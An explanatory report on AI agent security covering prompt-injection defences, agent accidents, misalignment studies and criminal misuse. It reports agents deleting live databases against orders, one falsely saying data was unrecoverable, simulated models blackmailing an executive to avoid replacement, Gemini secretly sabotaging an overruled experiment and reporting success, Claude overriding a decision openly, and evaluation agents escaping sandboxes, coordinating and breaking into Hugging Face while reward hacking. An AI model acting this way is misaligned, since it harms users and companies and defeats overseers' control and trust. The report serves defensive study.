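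Such training has made attack success rates much lower. Single attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview when it was operating a computer, compared with 17.8% against Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. But indirect attacks, which are hidden in content the agent reads, remain harder to stop than direct attacks, which are easy to trace to the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time, some 75 times as often. The two sets of attacks were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

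### Filters and the problem of adaptive attackers

Many products add a classifier, a separate program that examines incoming text and tries to block injections before the agent reads them. This works against crude attacks, like most of those on the open web, but less well against an email that reads like ordinary office correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack of this type, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that succeeded half the time in testing. OpenAI says classifiers usually miss such attacks because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

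With safeguards, 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer succeeded 57.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% without them. This improvement is useful, but a firm could not rely on it against a persistent attacker. The risk also depends heavily on the setting, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards.

A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks can still fail against attacks designed to beat it. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to each defence broke several whose reported attack success rate had been zero. Something similar happened with Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a classifier instead of asking a person to approve each step. A company that Anthropic had hired tested it with Claude Opus 5, running 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded.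 In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) then reported that an attack designed for that product succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

The two results are compatible. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might do, finding no failures among them would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 4% of possible scenarios were exploitable. Attackers search for any that are exploitable instead of choosing at random.

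### Removing one of three ingredients

The designs that security engineers trust more do not depend on recognising an attack. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who had given prompt injection its name three years earlier, described a "lethal trifecta" of three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

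An agent that can read an attacker's text, access private data and send data out can be instructed by that text to leak the private data. Removing any one of these three abilities makes this kind of theft impossible, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

Meta broadened the idea later that year in its "Agents Rule of Two", which says that an agent working without supervision may have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. The main change from Willison's version is that the third property now includes changing things, which covers harms that leak no data, such as paying the wrong account.

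The invoice agent could satisfy the rule in several ways.

| Design | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or sends things | Unattended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads supplier emails and drafts a report, with no outgoing connection | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Compares prices on public websites and posts requests for quotes | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Pays bills that staff have entered in the firm's own ledger | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
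| Reads supplier emails and pays the invoices in them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs a check |

The rule's main weakness is that only the last design does the whole job the firm wanted. The rule also takes care to apply. Access to an inbox gives an agent two of the three properties, because the inbox holds the firm's private correspondence and anyone can write to it. Web access can add the third even if the agent only reads pages, because the addresses it requests can carry data out. If the agent keeps notes, text from Monday's emails may reach Tuesday's session, so the notes also count as untrusted input.

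The Rule of Two is best read as a minimum. Willison welcomed it but objected that two properties can be enough to make an agent dangerous. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do damage without access to private data. In the second row of the table, for example, a hostile website could get the firm's agent to post something embarrassing under the firm's name.

### Planning before reading

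Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposed a more ambitious design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It lets an agent have all three properties but prevents untrusted text from determining what the agent does. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which sees untrusted content.

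Suppose the clerk asks the agent to find the paper supplier's latest invoice and pay it if the total matches the purchase order. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and the account number, looks up the purchase order, compares the totals and, if they match, makes the payment.
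2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second model reads it and returns only the total and the account number in a fixed format. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from the account number in the email inherits the email's label.
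5. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policy. The policy might say that an account number must come from the firm's own supplier list or from the clerk. This one came from an email, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the clerk.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. The instruction may completely fool the second model, but that model cannot send anything, and the program has no line that forwards invoices. The planning model never receives the instruction. This protection does not weaken if the attacker tries 200 times.

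If the thief instead supplies a false account number, the second model will extract it and the program will try to pay it. Only the policy in the last step stops the payment. CaMeL guarantees that the agent follows the clerk's plan and the firm's policy, but it doesn't make up for gaps in that policy. If the firm had forgotten to write a rule about account numbers, the thief would get the money without changing the agent's plan.

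CaMeL moderately reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday work such as handling email and bank transfers, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. The completion rate could drop further in open-ended work, where an agent often needs to read something before it can know what to do next.

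CaMeL does not stop an injection from corrupting the content of an answer. If the clerk asks for a summary of an email, the attacker can still make the summary false. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may sometimes be able to infer private information from how a program behaves, such as whether it continues or stops. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If they require the clerk to approve too many harmless actions, the clerk may start approving everything.

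Simpler designs follow the same principle, that outside text should not be able to trigger a consequential action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several. In one, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. An invoice agent built this way might mark each request from staff as "pay", "query" or "pass to accounts", and ordinary software would do the rest. In another, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a very limited answer, such as yes or no, so that one malicious invoice cannot affect how the agent handles the others. Both designs are easier to build than CaMeL but less flexible.

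A less strict approach is to leave the agent as it is and check each tool call before it runs. Zhao and colleagues combined such a check with a filter on incoming text and tested it with GPT-5.3-Codex on LivePI, their own set of attacks. The combination blocked or sent to a person every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, and it interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in harmless work. However, they designed it for the attacks in LivePI and warn against treating it as general protection. An attacker who adapts to it might defeat it, as others have defeated earlier defences.

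### Whether the problem has a solution

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expects to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. Gavish (2026) says much the same about Google's products in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. Scams work because people are inattentive or too trusting, which they can learn not to be, whereas prompt injection works because of how language models are built, so it is up to OpenAI to find a technical fix. Until there is one, the article argues, using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify.

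This is a fair point about responsibility, but it assumes that an agent is safe only if its model can recognise every hostile instruction. In a later article, from March 2026, OpenAI recommends treating an agent the way a company treats support staff who can give refunds. The company expects some customers to fool its staff, so it trains them but also limits how much they can refund and flags suspicious requests. For agents, OpenAI looks for combinations of a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an action the attacker could use to do harm. A safeguard on the sink still works after the attack has fooled the model.

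One of ChatGPT's safeguards of this type checks whether the agent is about to send something it learned in the conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks for consent, or blocks the request. For web links, OpenAI says the safeguard is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address of a page it fetches, and that it does not make the page trustworthy or its instructions harmless.

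With good design, a firm can rule out certain outcomes without having to detect attacks. It can ensure that no email causes a payment to an unlisted account, or that the agent never sends the customer list to a stranger. But it cannot rule out harm from actions that are part of the agent's normal duties. A hostile email might still get the agent to pay a listed supplier too early, or to leave an urgent complaint out of its morning summary. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attack made the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read without mentioning it.

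How well an agent can be protected depends largely on how well the user can describe the job beforehand. OpenAI advises people not to tell an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed", because that much freedom makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. CaMeL would also have trouble with that request, because its planning model cannot write the program until somebody has read the emails.

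## Harm done by agents that nobody attacked

An invoice agent can cause harm even if it never reads a hostile email. It can make a mistake, such as paying the same bill twice, or take a misaligned action, such as marking a disputed bill as settled to meet a deadline. Ordinary limits work better against mistakes than against an agent that keeps looking for a way to reach its goal.

### Why long tasks fail

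Small error rates compound over a long task. If nothing corrects the errors, the chance of finishing without one falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore take on tasks about ten times as long at the same risk.

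Catching errors helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps stay wrong. Its chance of finishing a hundred-step task correctly rises from 37% to 90%. Coding agents often work this way, since they can run a test, see the failure and rewrite the faulty line.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it can undo the step that caused it. If a chatbot writes a command that would delete the wrong files, the user can ask for a better one before anyone runs it, but an agent that runs the same command has already deleted the files.

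Most steps in a typical task are harmless or easy to reverse. Suppose a task has 100 steps, only two of which are irreversible, and each step is 99% reliable. The chance of at least one error is 63%, but the chance of an error in an irreversible step is only 2%. An operator can therefore prevent most lasting harm by protecting a few steps, if someone has identified them.

### Two deleted databases

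In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. The database held records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything and, according to SaaStr, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

The deletion was possible because the agent had permission to change the live database while it was developing the app. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and Replit offered no way to enforce it.

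The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he managed to recover it. SaaStr calls the false statement a lie, but puts the word in quotation marks. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr's account supports the second explanation, because the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

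Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating test databases from live ones. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions use the test database. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can only plan, but SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. The agent's access token had broad permissions that let it reach the live system. The hosting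 company, Railway, let a single command delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. PocketOS had to start rebuilding its data by hand. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

The Replit case is close to being a misaligned action, because the agent ignored explicit orders. But "mistake" is the better description, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that deleting the data served any goal. A badly written script with the same access could have caused either loss. However, a programmer can read and test a script beforehand, whereas these agents chose to delete data in situations nobody had planned for.

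Two well-documented accidents cannot show how often such things happen. Nobody has published the number of similar sessions that ended without harm.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence on misaligned actions comes from simulations that Anthropic and outside collaborators ran in 2025 with 16 models from several developers. *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes the main scenario:

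1. The model worked for a fictional company, with access to its email and a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness.
2. It read emails revealing that the company was adopting a global outlook, that a newer model would replace it immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair.
3. The scenario discouraged milder responses. It told the model, for example, that the decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.
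4. The researchers counted a response as blackmail only if a second AI model judged it to be blackmail and a program found the right address and threatening words in the email.

All 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. With one exception, the models behaved harmlessly when the researchers removed the threats to the models and their missions, so finding a secret was not enough by itself to make them blackmail people.

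An obvious objection is that the researchers built a story in which blackmail was the natural next step, and Anthropic accepted much of this. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models cancelled an emergency alert and let the executive die.

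Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute develop the objection further in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). They argue that the blackmail study shows models can produce the behaviour, but provides little evidence of how often this would happen in a less contrived setting.

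Critics question whether a model in a fictional scenario has motives at all. It may be playing a role, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly is not therefore likely to be violent. A model told to pursue two conflicting goals may also just waver between them, which would not be alarming if the goals concerned something trivial, such as which dessert to recommend.

The objection is right that the 96% should not be read as the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its user. It is less reassuring about harm, because an agent playing a villain may have a real email account. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. This fits the role-play explanation, but it also means that a real situation resembling such a story could be dangerous.

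*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This somewhat resembled blackmail. It was much milder, but no researcher had designed the situation to produce it.

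### Sabotage in newer simulations

Lynch and colleagues also tested newer models in simulations closer to ordinary office work. In one, the agent is helping an AI company with a training experiment. The agent has objected that the training would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the project lead has overruled it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it altered the experiment so that the training had no effect, then reported success. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved materials.

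Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Most of them sometimes intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Open interference is easier to correct, but a company would still not want an agent that overrides its decisions this often.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model.

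Another simulation shows that it is not always clear what an agent ought to do. In it, a company founder has taken $35,000 for himself and left it out of the figures he sends investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 discovered this and used the founder's laptop to warn the investors, after he had told it to stop acting. An agent that does this will sometimes misread the accounts and harm an honest founder, though many people would sympathise with the warning. GPT-5.5 could have declined to send any more notices, which would have avoided both furthering the fraud and risking a false accusation.

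### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed real companies, although OpenAI had meant only to measure how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

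Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from this group. Stuck agents found a way to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, into Hugging Face, and eventually into part of OpenAI's own research network.

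According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

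Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and inform the police. It did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection four days later. The attack also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The known damage was modest compared with the access the agents had gained.

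When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers.

### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test, although early reports said they wanted to steal the answers. Many agents had already found a shortcut to the right answer, but they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

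"Motive" here means what the agents' written reasoning suggests. That reasoning often shows that they recognised the problem. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another refused to take part, calling the activity "clearly unethical". A third hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead, an example of how behaviour can spread between agents.

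Training had probably encouraged some of this. Developers call it reward hacking when a model completes a task in an unintended way that still earns a high score. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the internal model had rewarded attempts to probe the test environment, and that these attempts became more common during the run. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible.

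The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about events. METR's investigators could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no deliberate deception by that model but could not rule it out.

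OpenAI had also missed warnings. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has since made several changes:

- It has isolated risky research work more strictly and restricted its internet access.
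- It requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.
- After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.
- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

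OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says this work delayed its research and came at significant cost.

Other developers' agents have misbehaved too. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report covering agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and escaping from sandboxes. These incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company or to invented scenarios, though a count doesn't show how often it occurs.

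### When a model suspects a test

Simulations are weaker evidence about real use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a simulation. In the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and models from other developers in at most 2. Lynch and colleagues took their main examples from runs in which the model wrote nothing of this kind, but they say this cannot rule out subtler forms of awareness.

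Summerfield and colleagues think some claims about models' awareness of being tested go too far. In one study, models could tell whether a transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. Summerfield's group compares this to an image classifier, which can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors.

If a model often suspects that it is being tested, its overall failure rate could understate how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 of 100 scenarios and misbehaves in 3, for an overall failure rate of 3%. If all 3 failures were among the 5 scenarios in which it suspected nothing, its failure rate in those scenarios would be 60%.

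Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not, though these numbers are too small to show much. The agents that attacked Hugging Face openly discussed how OpenAI would score them. They knew they were in a test and still harmed a real company, so a developer cannot assume that a model will behave well when it recognises a test.

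### What each safeguard would have stopped

Security engineers already have standard protections against programs that go wrong. The table applies seven of them to the cases above, treating the blackmail scenario as if it had happened at a real company.

| Safeguard | Harm it could have prevented or reduced | Harm it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Both deletions, since neither agent needed power to delete live data | A blackmail email from an agent whose job includes sending email |
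| Short-lived credentials | The agents' use of credentials they found exposed online, which helped them into Hugging Face | The Replit deletion, because the agent had access as part of its current session |
| Sandbox | The Replit deletion, if the agent had worked on a separate copy of the data | The Hugging Face break-in, which started inside a sandbox |
| Restricted outbound network access | The Hugging Face break-in, if the restriction had held | The Replit deletion, because the agent already had access to the database |
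| Spending and rate limits | Part of the Hugging Face break-in, which took thousands of actions over several days | Either deletion, or a single blackmail email |
| Staged changes | Both deletions, by holding them until someone had checked them | The Hugging Face break-in, because the agents did not go through any approved process |
| Backups | Permanent loss of data at PocketOS, if it had kept them separately | Theft of data from Hugging Face, or a threat already sent |

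Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, would have done the most to prevent the deletions. Operators can easily get this wrong by restricting an agent's instructions but forgetting to limit its access. The agents' permissions did not enforce the boundaries implied by Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's staging area.

Short-lived credentials expire after a set time, so a key left on a public website soon becomes useless. They offer little protection against an agent using a valid key. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so even a one-minute token would have lasted long enough for the deletion, unless its permissions were narrower. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* recommends searching for exposed credentials before an attacker or an agent finds them, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't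 easily move to the next.

Limits on spending and speed are useful against long campaigns. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning accounted for most of the incident. A smaller budget would have ended many of their runs sooner, but it would also have made the test less informative, since OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do with plenty of time.

Staged changes and backups both make actions reversible. A staged change goes to a test copy, or waits for a fixed period, before it affects the live system. A backup lets the operator restore the earlier state, but only if the agent cannot delete the backup. The invoice firm could copy its ledger every night to storage that the agent can't reach. Neither measure helps once confidential information has left the firm, because the firm cannot take back a customer list that a stranger has seen. Operators should therefore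 be stricter about what an agent can send out than about what it can change in a system with good backups.

### How far limits can be enough

Limits alone are almost enough to protect against mistakes. Simple access restrictions would have prevented both deletions, even if the same models had made the same wrong decisions. Better models would make such errors less often, but operators can restrict access without waiting for them.

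The Hugging Face break-in supports Cotra's view that developers cannot rely on stronger sandboxes alone. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still got out by combining several previously unknown flaws. But other protections were missing. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, though it made that estimate after the break-in, and the monitoring might do less well against an unfamiliar attack. The incident does not show that several independent barriers would have failed together.

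A sandbox is also much more likely to hold if agents rarely try to leave it. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and harness of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This shows that the behaviour depends on the setting as well as on training, though it is the company's own result on a test related to the incident.

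Agents can do some kinds of harm without escaping their restrictions. The simulated blackmailer was allowed to send email, and Gemini was allowed to edit the experiment it sabotaged. The invoice agent must be able to mark bills as settled to do its job. Even if the firm caps the agent's payments, backs up the ledger and cuts off its internet access, the agent could still mark a disputed bill as settled to meet the deadline. To prevent that, the firm needs a model that won't do it, or a person who compares the ledger with the dispute before the supplier notices.

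## What a malicious user gains from an agent over a text-only model

A company can restrict its own agent, but a criminal will give an agent every tool that helps. In computer break-ins, an agent now lets a criminal do much more than a chatbot would, mainly because it does work that used to take a skilled person's time. For some other crimes, the difference is small.

### Advice and execution

Suppose a fraudster wants to break into small firms' email and change the bank details on their invoices. A static model that doesn't refuse can explain how such break-ins work, write the false invoices and suggest what to try when something fails. The fraudster still has to find the firms, run each command, work out which part of the result matters and keep going for hours. This takes skill, because general advice often fails on a particular computer, and a beginner may not know how to describe the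 failure to the model. An agent can run the command, read the error message and try something else itself.

The boundary between a text-only model and an agent isn't sharp, because a person can copy a chatbot's commands into a computer and paste the results back, doing by hand what an agent's software does automatically. A patient fraudster might get into one firm this way, but attacking 500 firms would take a large team. An agent adds most for people who lack skill or have many targets, and least for an expert with one target and plenty of time.

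### Malicious tasks on a real computer

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, made an early attempt to measure what agents would do for a malicious user. They wrote 52 tasks that required control of a computer, such as disabling its firewall or leaking confidential information. Each model worked in a sandbox for up to 15 steps, using either a terminal or a graphical interface. A program then checked whether the harm had happened. The researchers used no special wording to get around refusals.

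Another 52 requests mostly asked for harmful text, such as a fake news story. The models received these both as chatbots and as agents with a terminal. The table gives the percentage of these requests that some of the models completed.

| Model | Computer tasks, by terminal | Computer tasks, by graphical interface | Harmful text, as chatbot | Harmful text, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
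| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 88 | 29 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 17 | 10 | 44 |

GPT-5 refused about as often with either interface, turning down 29 of the 52 computer tasks in the terminal and 31 in the graphical interface. But it was more capable in the terminal, where it completed 22 of the 23 tasks it accepted, compared with 11 of 21 in the graphical interface. Its refusals were therefore almost the only thing that prevented harm in the terminal.

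Tools added little ability on the text requests, since the agent only had to save its answer in a file. The higher rates for most agents probably reflect weaker refusals. The agents' instructions to try their best and not give up easily may have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, refused more often as an agent.

These models are more than a year old, so the results are best used as a baseline. Tian and colleagues also did not test how many of the computer tasks a person could complete with a chatbot's advice, so their figures measure what an agent will do for a criminal but not how much of it the criminal could have done without one.

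### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, describes the campaign as a shift from AI helping hackers to AI acting as the hacker.

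Outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the attack had been, and complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account. Anthropic itself said that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers could not trust its results without checking them.

Even if the estimate is right, it is a better measure of the labour an agent saves than of the skill it replaces, because the few decisions left to people may have been the hardest. The same team can handle up to five times as many targets when the agent does 80% of the work, and up to ten times as many when it does 90%.

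### What agents can do now

Agents have since become much better at this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test in which three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. Unlike in AISI's earlier networks, the designers didn't deliberately leave a weak route for the model to find, and they followed many standard defensive practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

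| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No one helped during the runs. Both Astra models carried out what AISI calls original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulated networks before. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

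Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether the models could have avoided detection. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers their starting position equivalent to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

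Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users or cloud systems, which often give attackers extra ways in. The network was also smaller than most company networks, so the models had less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

At $168 an attempt, an attacker can afford many failures. If an agent got into only one real network in a hundred, each success would cost about $16,800 in computing on average. A gang that expects to collect more than that from a victim could still make a profit. This estimate leaves out the cost of getting past OpenAI's safeguards and the chance that one of the 99 failures leads the police to the gang.

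### How much comes from the tools

The gain depends on both the agent's tools and the model's ability, and the two effects can't be cleanly separated. In Tian and colleagues' study, GPT-5 completed half as many tasks when it had to use a graphical interface. On AISI's network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed where the Astra models succeeded every time, although AISI notes that Sol might have done better with more time or different instructions.

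A good harness can partly make up for a weaker model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the differences between models in Booz Allen's tests disappeared when cheap software ran them. Nearly every model did well against a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine leading models scored zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of real software. For hard problems like this, the model's own ability seems to matter most.

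Most criminals don't need to solve hard problems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers are using agent software that security testers built to find weaknesses with permission. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. But the agents are faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them.

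The rise is recent. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed an increase in attacks to match the record number of security fixes from software makers. That month, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that there was good evidence that attackers used AI for phishing messages, copied websites and parts of break-ins, but little evidence that they routinely used it to discover new flaws. He suspected that attackers could still make enough money from old ones.

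Outside the laboratory, malicious users have so far gained mainly labour from agents. AISI's test suggests that skill could soon become a larger part of the gain, at least for anyone who can use a model like the one tested without its safeguards.

### Where a static model is nearly as dangerous

An agent adds little when a piece of text is enough to do the harm. A fraudster who wants a persuasive letter to an elderly man can get it from a chatbot and send it himself. The same is true of a forged reference or a fake news story. An agent becomes useful when the fraudster wants to send thousands of letters, each based on research into its recipient, and have the replies answered for him.

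An agent also adds less when the remaining work is physical. Bengio and colleagues list weapon design among the ways to misuse even an AI that only answers questions. Someone trying to make a poison or a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and an agent with a web browser cannot do the lab work. It could search the literature or order supplies, but a static model that explains the difficult step may already have provided the most dangerous part. Developers who worry about these uses therefore have to control what the model will say, whether or not it has tools.

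Experts also gain less from an agent. An intelligence agency already has its own software and trained staff, so it may want a model mainly to answer difficult technical questions. But its staff is still limited, which may be why the group in Anthropic's report used an agent.

### Controlling who gets the model

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, people can use the model only through servers run by the developer or its partners. The developer can then choose its customers, watch what they do and end their access.

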